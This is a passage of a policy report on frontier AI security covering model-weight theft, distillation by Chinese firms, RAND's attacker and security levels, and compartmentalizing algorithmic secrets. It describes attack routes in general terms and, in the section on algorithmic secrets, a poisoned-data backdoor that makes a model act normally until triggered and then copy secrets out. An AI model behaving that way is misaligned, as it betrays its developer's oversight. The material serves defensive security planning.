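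These numbers come from the version of the scenario in which both sides race, so they don't show what would happen if OpenBrain paused. OpenBrain would have found it very hard to make use of a pause in April 2027, because its rival was working at 80 per cent of OpenBrain's speed and had its recent weights.

The inputs are mostly judgements. Dean assumes that the American government finds out about the theft within a month. Ten workshop participants he polled put the chance of that at 46.9 per cent, and he raised it because the government in his scenario pays closer attention to AI. He also assumes that about 1 per cent of OpenBrain's staff with access to its main secrets, or 20 people out of 2,000, are leaking them by the end of 2026. He started from half that rate, which he considered roughly in line with the share of spies in the Manhattan Project. He expected China to begin merging its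 AI companies into a single national project in mid-2026, but Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot were still releasing their own models that November. If Chinese companies keep their chips separate, the forecast overstates DeepCent's compute and its gain from the theft.

A rival state's gain from a theft depends most on how much AI systems speed up research, and nobody has observed a speed-up close to a thousandfold. If the speed-up is modest, the stolen model is mainly a good product that goes out of date within months.

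### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also shrink a lead without stealing any weights, through distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses the term in its title for covert distillation, often in breach of the developer's terms of use. The copy's quality depends partly on how many outputs the rival can collect and how much compute it has for training.

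Training a model on a stronger model's answers saves money because those answers contain the results of expensive training. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that American companies now spend more than half their compute on reinforcement learning and related techniques, in which a model finds good solutions by trial and error. A copier skips much of that search and trains on the solutions. In one study, a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent after it was trained on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model.

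Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how much Chinese companies collect. Wildeford and Bearman's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* reports that Anthropic found over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed them to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic later accused Alibaba alone of more than 151 million exchanges in three months. These are Anthropic's own counts, and the company wants Congress to outlaw the practice.

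The Institute for Progress estimated that distillation recovers about six and a half months of the 13-month delay that a lack of compute should cause China. 80,000 Hours likens this to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. Ho guesses that distillation makes a tenfold compute gap several times smaller but doesn't close it. Both estimates rely on a few experiments with DeepSeek's R1 model, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

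Other writers think the distillation campaigns that companies have documented matter less. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls their actual impact "very mixed" and describes most distillation as the fairly benign use of one model to clean up and process training data. ChinaTalk's writer thinks that China gains somewhat more than six and a half months from following the United States, but that estimate includes advantages other than distillation, such as buying training data for a fraction of the price a few months after American companies bought it.

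CNAS (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security, notes that distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, bypasses the protections American companies have paid for, because the copier never needs the weights. The American company's chips produce the answers, which frees the copier's own chips for other work. Once one Chinese company has trained a model this way, others can distil from it.

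### The accusation of September 2026

The FBI and two other American agencies made an unusually detailed official accusation on 8 September 2026, in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said that the companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". (The NSA is the National Security Agency and CISA the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.)

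The agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' strategy. They said that Moonshot had used a large amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million was misleading because it left out the cost of data acquired through distillation. They advised American companies to watch for suspicious accounts, share information with one another, and subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers.

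According to the agencies, DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But Epoch's records date GPT-5 to August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to the end of that September, both after that period. DeepSeek could have used them for later versions of V3, but then the agencies' dates are wrong. The error does not undermine the general claim, which matches what the companies have reported, but it is a reason to be careful with the finer details.

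China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day. It called the accusation baseless and distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry accused Washington of a double standard, saying that American developers had disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

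The ministry mostly defended the practice. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that in talks that July, Chinese officials had said they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitments. The American case that it is theft rests largely on fraudulent user accounts and broken terms of use. The months of lead lost to distillation matter more to the leader than whether it is legally theft.

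### What distillation cannot copy

A rival that copies a model by distillation, which means training on its answers, can't copy a model that the developer keeps in-house. That may be the model that matters most if automated research begins before release. Distillation also gives the rival little direct help in overtaking the developer. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports two explanations, that he wanted to avoid trouble with the White House and that he thought copying Claude could at best keep narrowing the gap.

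Copies much smaller than the original model perform much worse. Ho compares DeepSeek's R1, which uses 37 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) at a time, with smaller copies. On a hard mathematics test, R1 scored 79.8 per cent, a copy with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 per cent. Ho also suspects that copies do better on standard tests than in general use. A company probably still needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning, with the necessary chips and training environments, to build strong reasoning across many kinds of task.

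The White House claimed in an April 2026 memorandum that models distilled without authorisation do not fully match the originals' performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true, citing the cybersecurity skills of the Chinese model GLM 5.1. A company can combine distilled data with good training of its own, so a distilled model may outperform the original at particular tasks even if it is weaker overall.

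American companies are also making copying harder. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for attempts to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence shows that copiers collect 90 to 99 per cent less data, though it expects them to find ways round the new measures. ChinaTalk adds that hiding the reasoning protects coding ability poorly, since a customer can still see the code a model writes and the steps it takes, and can run tests to check whether the code works.

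If American companies held back new models for six months, their Chinese competitors would lose about six months of new outputs to learn from through distillation, and one writer concludes that the true gap might hardly change. That argument depends on the weights staying secret. A rival state that stole them would have the unreleased model, could see all of its reasoning and could ask it as many questions as its chips allowed. The better companies become at stopping distillation, the more a rival state would gain from stealing the weights.

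## Protecting model weights: five levels of attacker and defence

How hard it is to protect a model's weights depends on who wants them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts attackers into five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and describes the defences a developer would need against each. These defences make up the security levels SL1 to SL5, so SL3, for example, is meant to stop an OC3 attacker. The study covers only theft or copying of the weights, not sabotage. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since drawn up a matching scale for algorithmic secrets.

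### Who the attackers are

| Level | Typical attackers |
|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers, and more experienced ones who attack at random |
| OC2 | Professional hackers working alone, and capable groups making a moderate effort |
| OC3 | Major criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies, on standard operations |
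| OC5 | The most capable states, on the handful of operations they care about most |

The levels describe operations rather than countries, so the same intelligence service can work at OC4 against one target and at OC5 against another. An OC4 operation has about 100 people, a year and a budget of $10 million. An OC5 operation has about 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion. Its staff have expertise years ahead of anything public, and they can use their government's legal powers, its ability to intercept communications and the access it has built up over decades. The top state attackers in the argument about leads are at OC5.

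RAND thought the most cyber-capable countries could run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year. A developer with a valuable model should therefore expect routine OC4 attacks, and OC5 attacks once a rival government ranks the model among its top few targets.

The budgets leave out most of what a state has already paid for. For example, it might cost $500,000 to buy or develop a way of taking over a computer through an unknown flaw in the Chrome browser, but an intelligence agency that already has one can reuse it for very little.

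A government could also go beyond OC5. The levels are thresholds on a continuum, and RAND stopped at an operation with 1,000 people and $1 billion. That budget is a tenth of the $10 billion that Amodei said the industry was starting to spend on a model. The director of the FBI implied in 2023 that China had more than 175,000 hackers, so 1,000 people would be less than 1 per cent of them. A government that believed superintelligence was close could justify a much larger operation, and RAND's scale has no security level to match it.

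### How RAND rated the attack routes

RAND's researchers listed 38 routes by which an attacker could reach the weights or get closer to them. They included a route if they found evidence that someone had used it successfully in the real world, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases of its use that had never become public.

The routes fall into nine groups. Four cover ordinary hacking, such as stealing passwords or finding a less protected copy of the file. The other five cover AI-specific attacks, ways into isolated networks, physical access, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which means bribing, blackmailing or planting employees. Physical access is the largest group, with seven routes, including an armed break-in and a military takeover.

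The researchers interviewed 32 experts, although they give the number as 31 in their conclusion. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. The others were six national security officials, six people from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two specialists in insider threats.

The experts rated how feasible each route was for each level of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), for a total of 190 scores. The researchers then showed them draft scores, collected corrections and held workshops where the experts could debate the scores. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the routes. The final scores are the researchers' rough estimate of the middle of expert opinion, and they disregarded any claim that known cases contradicted.

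Each score estimates how likely a single operation is to complete one useful step against an average technology company with only SL1 defences. Stealing a frontier model usually takes several steps against a better-defended target, so a score is not the chance of stealing one. The scores describe what was feasible in 2024.

RAND used the scores to assign defences to security levels. A measure that blocks a route goes into the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1 for that route. RAND then adjusted the lists with the experts. Eight routes scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company that has only worried about criminals may never have thought about them.

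The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers, but disagreed much more about OC4 and OC5 and about physical, supplier and human routes. The evidence is therefore weakest for the attackers that a plan with a controlled lead must defend against. RAND also warned that the scores may be too low, because a list based on public cases misses secret operations, and many of its national security experts said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public.

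### From ordinary good practice to SL3

A company reaches SL1 by using modern cloud services and commercial security products sensibly, which is enough to stop amateurs.

At SL2, the company applies the industry's best practices everywhere. It keeps the weights on servers in guarded data centres, encrypts them in storage and in transit, and stores the encryption keys in a separate management system. Staff need a physical security key for sensitive actions, and the company logs those actions and tracks every copy of the weights. It also pays outsiders to look for flaws. OC2 attackers look for easy targets and won't spend months on a hard one, so the company mainly needs to leave no weak spot, such as a forgotten copy or a poorly protected email account. SL2 does not protect against dishonest employees, whom RAND considered one of the biggest risks to a company at this level.

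An OC3 attacker may be an employee or may have taken over an employee's laptop, so RAND designed SL3 on the assumption that someone hostile already has access. The company reduces the number of people who may use the weights and has them work through a narrow software interface that lets them run the model but makes the weights hard to copy. Sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. The company also monitors for insider threats, sets decoys that reveal intruders, and hires an elite outside team to attack its systems with full knowledge of their design and code.

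The software that touches the weights should be as small and simple as possible to limit the attack surface, which is everything an attacker can reach and probe. RAND cites the security researcher Mark Dowd's view that a persistent attacker will eventually find a flaw somewhere in that surface.

RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that no company could secure its weights without cutting the number to the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or unworkable. An interface that lets researchers use the model without being able to copy it makes the choice easier, because those researchers are much less of a risk.

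### SL4: limits built into hardware

A state has resources that criminals lack, including large stocks of zero-days (software flaws that the maker doesn't yet know about). In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, who led the RAND study, said that China gets some of its zero-days by requiring any researcher or organisation with a presence in the country to report newly found flaws to the government, which passes them to its hacking units. Nevo also thought that machine-learning software was unusually insecure, because companies were rushing to market and had built it on large collections of other people's code.

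A company facing OC4 therefore can't rely on any particular program to work as intended. At SL4 it isolates the storage of the weights and moves its most important protections into hardware. It also goes from two independent security layers to four, so an attacker with a zero-day for one still has three to get through.

One hardware protection is a physical limit on the speed of the link that carries data out of the system holding the weights. Even an attacker who controls all the software inside can't send the file over the link any faster, so stealing it this way takes at least as long as the file's size divided by the link's speed.

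Suppose the weights take up 10 terabytes. For the theft to take at least two years, the company has to limit the link to about 160 kilobytes a second. At about four bytes per token, that is roughly 40,000 tokens a second, which is enough for thousands of people to read the model's answers at once, but a popular chatbot needs far more.

Automated research makes the limit on outgoing data harder to keep. If 160,000 copies of the model each wrote 10 tokens a second and all of it left the protected system, the link would have to carry 6.4 megabytes a second. An attacker who controlled that link could remove the weights in about 18 days. Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to send less out, such as removing the model's reasoning from its answers, or having it write only high-level plans for experiments and leaving weaker models outside to carry them out. They also note that the limit only works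 if the weights are much larger than the outputs the company needs. A thief could weaken the limit further by compressing the weights.

RAND's experts were split on such limits. Some called them an incredibly useful tool that need not hinder legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very costly. The experts agreed much more about confidential computing, in which the chip keeps data encrypted except inside the protected area where it does the calculation. Without it, someone who controls the host computer may be able to read the weights while the model is running. The experts saw it as the obvious next step, but in mid-2024 it was not ready for everyday use.

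SL4 also requires the company to test its employees' integrity occasionally, vet its investors and ban unauthorised devices. Some security staff must have experience dealing with intelligence agencies, because a team that has only fought criminals won't know what to look for. The security team also needs enough authority to refuse when other departments ask it to compromise on security.

### SL5: what RAND thought it would take

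OC5 attackers have years to prepare, and they can use that time to compromise a supplier. Nevo's example was the SolarWinds attack, which investigators attribute to a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group hid a backdoor in the software updates of SolarWinds, a supplier to many large organisations. About 18,000 organisations installed the updates, and the attackers chose more than 200 of them to attack by hand. They had roughly 14 months of undetected access. To prevent this kind of attack, an SL5 developer would make its own hardware and software or get them from an extremely reliable source.

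Attackers can also observe the machines from outside. A computer's power use, sound and electromagnetic signals can all reveal what it is doing. Nevo described an encryption method whose secret key someone could work out from changes in power use. At SL5 the developer masks such signals with added noise and time delays.

Except for the copies that serve customers, SL5 developers keep the weights on a network with no outside connection. They supervise everyone who enters and disable most communication hardware. They use mathematical proofs to check that key hardware components behave as designed. Nobody may connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a fault that has stopped the service.

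The developer now needs eight independent layers of security. If an attacker had an even chance of beating each layer, it would get through two layers 25 per cent of the time, four layers 6 per cent of the time and eight layers 0.4 per cent of the time. These figures hold only if the layers are independent. Eight layers from the same supplier, or under the control of the same administrator, may offer little more protection than one.

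RAND defined SL4 as a system that can "likely" stop most standard operations by leading institutions. It defined SL5 more cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations". A developer could therefore implement every measure on the list and still lose its weights to an OC5 attacker. RAND also left out any solution that would need novel research, so the list may fall short of what is technically possible.

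RAND concluded in 2024 that "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible." It expected developers to need the national security community's help to put all the measures in place, and thought nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers. Its experts' opinions ranged from the view that the SL3 measures would stop everyone to the view that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

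The problem with the internet is less serious for a developer in a safety period. It could keep its newest model off the market and use it only on an isolated network, where its staff could still study it. It would lose revenue, and its research would slow. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes SL5 facilities for running models whose training is finished. The design uses one-way data links, with limited connectivity and fixed software. Those restrictions would be awkward for safety researchers, who need to retrain models and try out new code.

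### The SL5 Standard

Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of their standard in March 2026. It contains 43 controls in ten families, ranging from physical protection to supply chains. The controls are an overlay on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which means they keep the catalogue's wording and add requirements for a particular use. SP 800-53 already includes a control requiring two people to approve certain actions, but each organisation decides which actions. The SL5 version emphasises actions that involve the weights or their encryption keys. For work on the weights, one of the two people must come from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff.

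The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) also recommends overlays. It reviews the most widely used security standards and concludes that none was designed for AI training. Ordinary security tools inspect traffic going into and out of a data centre, but in training most of the traffic runs between chips inside it, where there may be nowhere to inspect it. Training also produces checkpoints, which are portable copies of the model saved so that a run can restart after a failure. Existing standards give too little guidance on protecting them.

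The SL5 Standard leaves out measures that need no long preparation, so a company would also need most of the controls from existing government baselines. But the standard covers more than RAND's 2024 list was designed to protect, including some algorithmic secrets, the data going into models and the availability of the systems.

The design places weight enclaves inside a wider SL5 network that has no outside connections. Researchers work in the wider network, and AI systems carry out experiments there. The enclaves hold the protected weights and the chips that use them. Only tested and digitally signed code can run in an enclave, and nobody can write code there interactively. Researchers can try new ideas quickly in the wider network without giving every experimental program access to the weights.

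The buildings follow parts of the rules for rooms where US agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence. Windows and wireless devices are banned, except for any windows that safety codes require. The racks in the enclaves must weaken electromagnetic signals by 100 decibels, which reduces their power ten-billion-fold. At least two authorised people must be present at all times, and anyone without the highest clearance needs an escort.

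Developers would have to vet staff with these privileges themselves, without the records available to the government. Thiergart and colleagues sort jobs into five sensitivity levels and have companies rescreen staff every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. They doubt that private vetting is enough against a top state attacker, and leave open whether the government would have to help. They are also unsure how much assurance a building's security certification gives if the company's own chief security officer issues it.

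The main hardware problem is that no commercial chip yet meets all the requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the host computer's processor to isolate their memory and check the code they run. An SL5 chip has to do both by itself, so that the weights stay safe even if an attacker controls the host. Chip makers' threat models also leave out physical attacks, and current chips cannot stop an attacker from extracting data by combining approved operations that are each harmless on their own. A developer has to give the manufacturer its requirements while the chip is still being designed, and the standard leaves open whether suitable chips will be ready in time.

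The main networking problem is connecting sites. Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices from different suppliers on every link between buildings, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. But they aren't sure that even this makes a long-distance link safe from a state. Enclaves in different buildings must not connect directly by network, and any transfer above a speed limit, which the standard doesn't specify, has to travel on encrypted disks or similar media. A developer might then be unable to train a single model across several sites. One speculative workaround is for the sites to exchange their training updates on physical media once a day.

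An isolated network still needs outside data, which may contain material designed to corrupt a model or make it misbehave. Companies would hold new data in a separate area, scan it automatically and have people review anything suspicious, but nobody knows how to detect such material reliably.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that current best practice at frontier AI organisations does not reach SL5.

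### NIST's draft on AI data centres

NIST has also started work on guidance for AI data centres. Its draft SP 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), compares them with the supercomputers that scientists use for simulations, which NIST covered in earlier guidance. The draft was produced with NIST's AI office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and came out in July 2026. It responds to the government's AI Action Plan, which called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres.

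The comparison shows which parts of the supercomputer guidance need changing. AI data centres have many more specialised chips packed closely together than supercomputers do. The part that connects them to the outside also does much more, and their storage often exchanges data with other systems, for example when a chatbot looks something up in a company's documents before answering. The threats Guo and Tomlinson analyse include attacks on the small controllers that administrators use to manage servers remotely.

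Guo and Tomlinson cover only the computing environment, leaving the site, the building, power and cooling, the supply chain and staff to a separate initiative. Buildings, staff, suppliers and purchasing account for 20 of the SL5 Standard's 43 controls. The data centre they describe also exchanges data with the outside world, which the SL5 network is not allowed to do. The draft could therefore help a developer run an ordinary AI data centre more securely, but withstanding a top state attacker would take much more. Following it is voluntary for private companies. Public comments closed on 25 September 2026, and NIST intends to base full security guidelines on the analysis.

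### Greenblatt's test

RAND's definition of SL5 specifies the attacker but not a probability of success or a time period. Ryan Greenblatt, who drew up Plans A to E, has suggested a rougher test that includes both. Security passes if a top-priority Chinese effort to steal the weights would have an 80 to 90 per cent chance of failing over two years. By top priority he meant one of the three or so cyberattacks that the Chinese state prioritised most that year. He thought this test was roughly the same as SL5.

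Greenblatt's test is easier to use in planning. It requires an 80 to 90 per cent chance of getting through two years without a theft, which means a risk of about 5 to 11 per cent a year if the yearly risk is constant. That is much stricter than Dean's definition, which requires a 95 per cent chance of defeating an attempt lasting up to two months. If China made one such attempt after another, each with the same independent chance of success, a defence would need a 98 to 99 per cent chance of defeating each one to pass Greenblatt's test.

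RAND's wording could describe a weaker defence, since a system that defeats 80 per cent of top-priority operations defeats "most" of them. If three states each ran one such operation against that system during a two-year safety period, and the outcomes were independent, the weights would have only a 51 per cent chance of staying secret. Greenblatt's test covers only China, so a developer with several capable enemies would need better protection than the test requires.

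One reader who had worked in formal security told Greenblatt that no measures could give a file in regular use that much protection for two years. In the reader's experience, organisations that ask for the highest level of assurance refuse the measures it requires, then adopt something much weaker and call it equivalent. He expected AI companies to reject the isolation and supply-chain rules in particular. Greenblatt did not claim that companies would adopt these rules, and he thought companies might soon need something stronger than SL5 because a rival might make an unprecedented effort to steal the weights.

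A developer can't check directly whether it passes either test. It can hire people to attack its systems, but no hired team has 1,000 people, several years and a state's powers of interception. Two years without a known theft would also be weak evidence, since most advanced intruders go undetected for years. For SL5, a developer has to rely mainly on expert judgement about whether its defences would work, and experts disagree most about these attackers.

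## Protecting algorithmic secrets

Limiting the speed of outgoing links can keep a thief from removing ten terabytes of weights for years, but a method may fit in a text message, so methods need their own defences. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published what they call the first systematic roadmap for protecting methods. It covers theft, leaks and copying, and leaves each company to decide which methods are worth protecting.

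### How the researchers built the framework

Twenty experts took part, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely. They judged which attack routes were feasible for attackers at each level of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and which routes a developer could block. The researchers combined these yes-or-no judgements into scores on a five-point scale, then compared the attackers' abilities with the strength of the defences to find levels that were too weak or too strong. They also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each.

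Four of the participants were security engineers, four led security teams, three specialised in human intelligence and only one was an AI researcher. The panel therefore knew more about how spies work than about how secrecy affects research. Readers can't check the panel's scores, because the appendix that the report cites for the full results describes compartments and contains no scores.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack routes in the same nine groups as RAND's 2024 study of weights, carrying over 38 and adding six. Three of the new routes involve watching or listening from outside the building, through a device hidden inside it, or over someone's shoulder. Two others are former employees who take their knowledge elsewhere, and elicitation, in which a spy steers a seemingly innocent conversation so that someone unknowingly gives something away. The last is poisoned training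 data, which could make a company's own model behave normally until triggered, then copy secrets to a less protected place.

A glimpse of a screen may be enough to steal an algorithmic method, though it is at best a step towards stealing model weights. In a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in eight countries, hired testers tried to pick up sensitive information just by looking. They succeeded in 91 per cent of attempts, and about half the attempts took less than 15 minutes.

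The experts thought that even amateurs could use several of the routes, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. These routes work mainly because the defender has been careless, so a company that loses a method may not have faced a skilled attacker.

### A short idea and a large pipeline

Size, access, medium and observability affect how hard a method is to keep secret. Transferability (how easily a method works on other models and chips) and shelf life affect how much a thief gains by stealing it. The table applies all six factors to two imaginary secrets: a training trick that takes a few lines to write down and a company's custom system for training its models.

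| Property | Short training trick | Large training pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Size | One person can memorise it | Tens of thousands of lines of code |
| Access | A few researchers at first, then anyone who can read the training settings | Many engineers, who run and repair it |
| Medium | Memories, chat messages, a line in a settings file | Code repositories, manuals, working habits |
| Observability | Probably leaves no trace in the product | Mostly hidden, though speed and price may give hints |
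| Transferability | Works on many models and chips | Partly tied to the company's own machines |
| Shelf life | Until somebody else has the same idea | Until the company changes its hardware or approach |

The company can protect the pipeline much as it protects weights, by keeping the code on central servers and watching for large transfers. A thief who gets the code still has to make it run on different machines, and may need help from someone who has worked on it. The company has nothing to watch for when someone steals the trick, so protecting it depends on how few people know it and how much the company can trust them.

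A pipeline is partly a collection of short tricks. An engineer who could never smuggle out the code could still describe its best ideas in a short conversation. The same method can exist in code, in a document and in someone's memory, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define a general level of protection for the whole company rather than a set of defences for each type of secret.

### Five levels of compartmentalization

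The insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, match the five levels of attacker. Each security level builds on the one below it and on the corresponding defences for weights. The levels differ most in compartmentalization, which means dividing information so that no person or system has access to all of it.

| Level | Attacker | How the company divides its methods | What researchers would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
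| ISL1 | Amateurs | No divisions | Very little |
| ISL2 | Professional opportunists | Informal "need to know" | Security training, formal exit procedures |
| ISL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Named compartments with access lists | Monitoring, no personal devices for research |
| ISL4 | States, on standard operations | Separate encryption keys, two-person approval | Travel approval, searches on leaving |
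| ISL5 | Top state attackers | Separate buildings and separate staff | Clearances, no remote work, perhaps housing on site |

The report follows one request through all the levels at an invented company. Dr Chen, a researcher who chooses training data, wants to know how the results of another team's recipe depend on the data. The recipe trains models with much less compute than competitors need.

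In a company with almost no security, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen saves it on her laptop. At ISL1 the company encrypts and logs its messages, but any employee can still open the recipe, so a thief needs only one employee's password.

At ISL2, Chen asks her manager, who asks the head of the other team. The head sends a summary of how the results vary with the data, but not the recipe, because Chen doesn't need it. This relies on managers' judgement and on a habit of not sharing everything.

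At ISL3 the company formalizes the boundary by putting the recipe in a compartment called ALPINE and Chen's work in one called SUMMIT. Staff sign a separate confidentiality agreement for each compartment they enter. An ALPINE researcher writes the summary, and the company logs the transfer. Monitoring software flags it because nothing has passed between the two compartments before. An employee working for a foreign intelligence service would have to make many such requests to collect the company's methods, which would create a noticeable pattern.

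At ISL4 two ALPINE researchers must approve the request. Chen's copy carries a unique mark, so if it turns up elsewhere the company knows whose copy leaked. Each compartment has its own encryption keys, so a hacker who controls every SUMMIT server still can't read ALPINE's files. The company may also plant slightly altered versions of a method and watch for them outside the company. Staff must report relationships that could expose them to pressure. People in sensitive jobs must take holidays, because a colleague covering for them may notice something wrong.

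At ISL5, Chen doesn't know who works in ALPINE. Her request goes through administrators who have no access to the technical content. Two researchers prepare the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff deliver it on a physical device under a two-person rule. Nobody works in two of the most sensitive compartments at once, so a state that recruits someone in one compartment has to recruit someone else to reach another.

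The story makes this look easier than it would be, because a summary is enough to answer Chen's question. Somebody has to combine the recipe with the data and train a model. ISL3 partly solves this with software that assembles the sensitive pieces only when a job runs and then removes them, so nobody needs to hold the complete set. That works for running a known recipe but doesn't help people decide what to try next. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. Whoever directs the research has to know about the work in all the compartments, so a spy would most want to recruit that person.

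Staffing is another difficulty with ISL5. The benchmark restricts the most sensitive methods to people cleared by a single country or equivalently vetted. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* reports that a standard government background check can take months or even years, and that by some measures nearly half of top-tier AI researchers come from China. An American company that accepted only cleared Americans could lose many of the people who produce its secrets. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests "clearance-like" mechanisms for AI companies, partly because they could improve compartmentalization.

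AI assistants can also undo the divisions between compartments. A coding assistant that can read a company's entire codebase may suggest a piece of ALPINE's code to someone who has no right to see it. An article in Fortune (2026) raises the same problem for intelligence agencies, which rely on need-to-know rules and would be giving every analyst an assistant that had learned everyone's secrets. Starting at ISL2, RAND's benchmarks control the use of secret methods as training data, and starting at ISL4, they ban assistants that send code to outside companies. A developer that automates its research would probably also need a separate AI system for each compartment, and would lose some of the speed it wanted from automation.

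### Why human sources worried the experts most

Workshop participants consistently ranked human intelligence as the top threat. The category includes bribery, blackmail, seduction, elicitation, planted job candidates, former employees and pressure on the company through its investors. They were especially concerned about employees who accidentally reveal information in casual conversation or conference talks.

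Algorithmic secrets leak unusually easily in AI research. Its culture rewards openness, and so few people work at the frontier that they meet repeatedly at the same events. They may not know which details are secret, since much of what they know could have been published a few years ago. A former employee may not realise that some ordinary know-how belongs to their old company.

In the best-documented case, cited in *AI Security Priorities*, a court convicted an engineer who had worked at Google of taking thousands of pages of the company's confidential AI material to benefit China, including chip designs and software for training advanced models. Controls on copying documents might have stopped him or caught him sooner. But convictions would mostly involve documents even if most secrets leaked by word of mouth, because conversations, unlike files, usually leave no evidence that a court can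 use.

Compartments can limit how much a company loses to dishonest insiders, even when they don't reduce the chance of having one. Suppose a company has ten important methods, 240 people who work on them, and an independent 1 per cent chance, the rate in Dean's forecast, that any given person is a leaker. If everyone knows every method, there is a 91 per cent chance of at least one leaker, in which case the company loses all ten. If only 24 people know each method, the chance of having a leaker is still 91 per cent, but on average the company loses only about two of the ten.

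Spies would try to recruit people in the most valuable compartment, or executives who know about all of them. Compartments can still greatly reduce the damage a single traitor does, even if they don't make traitors any rarer.

### Where the experts disagreed

The experts agreed that compartmentalization was essential and that the human threat was serious, and they agreed on most of what belongs in ISL1 and ISL2. They disagreed about physical security. Several from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproof rooms, shielded buildings and protection against leaking electromagnetic signals were necessary or worth the money, while most from the intelligence community thought these measures essential against states.

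Each side was probably judging from the attackers it knew. Intelligence officers have seen operations that never became public, while corporate security teams mostly deal with passwords and software flaws. A hidden microphone in the right room is much more useful for stealing a method than for stealing weights, and it can go undetected for years. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow a carved seal containing a listening device, which American intelligence did not find until 1952. But a state won't bother with a hidden microphone while it can hire a researcher or guess a password. Shielded rooms add little until a company has dealt with those easier routes, though a company that will need the rooms has to start planning them before then.

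The argument about productivity was different because both sides mostly agreed that the threat was real and that strong security would reduce productivity. They disagreed about whether protecting a particular company's secrets was worth the lost productivity. RAND takes no position on this either. It expects the security constraints to become noticeable at ISL3 and to change how a company operates at ISL4 and ISL5.

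*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which considers a joint AI project led by the United States, predicts that applying RAND's security levels for model weights would severely affect recruitment, retention and the speed of research. Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, warns that compartmentalizing research leaves fewer people looking at each problem. Nobody has measured how large these effects would be.

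Sella Nevo, who also worked on the 2026 report, told AI Frontiers that SL5 would not confine a whole company to secure rooms, because most staff never need to read the best model's weights directly. This is much less reassuring for training methods, because researchers need to know a method to improve it.

### Can anyone keep AI methods secret?

Some people think trying to protect algorithmic secrets is hopeless. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that confidentiality agreements can protect specific information but can't stop general expertise from spreading as researchers change jobs, so breakthroughs rarely stay within one institution or country. It cites a survey in which a third of AI-skilled workers with one to five years' experience had changed jobs in the previous year.

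Top researchers also change labs. In June 2026, Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) described the departures of Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, and Jumper as genuine defections from one lab to another. In August, Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) said that frontier AI now resembles a tightly connected ecosystem rather than isolated rivals.

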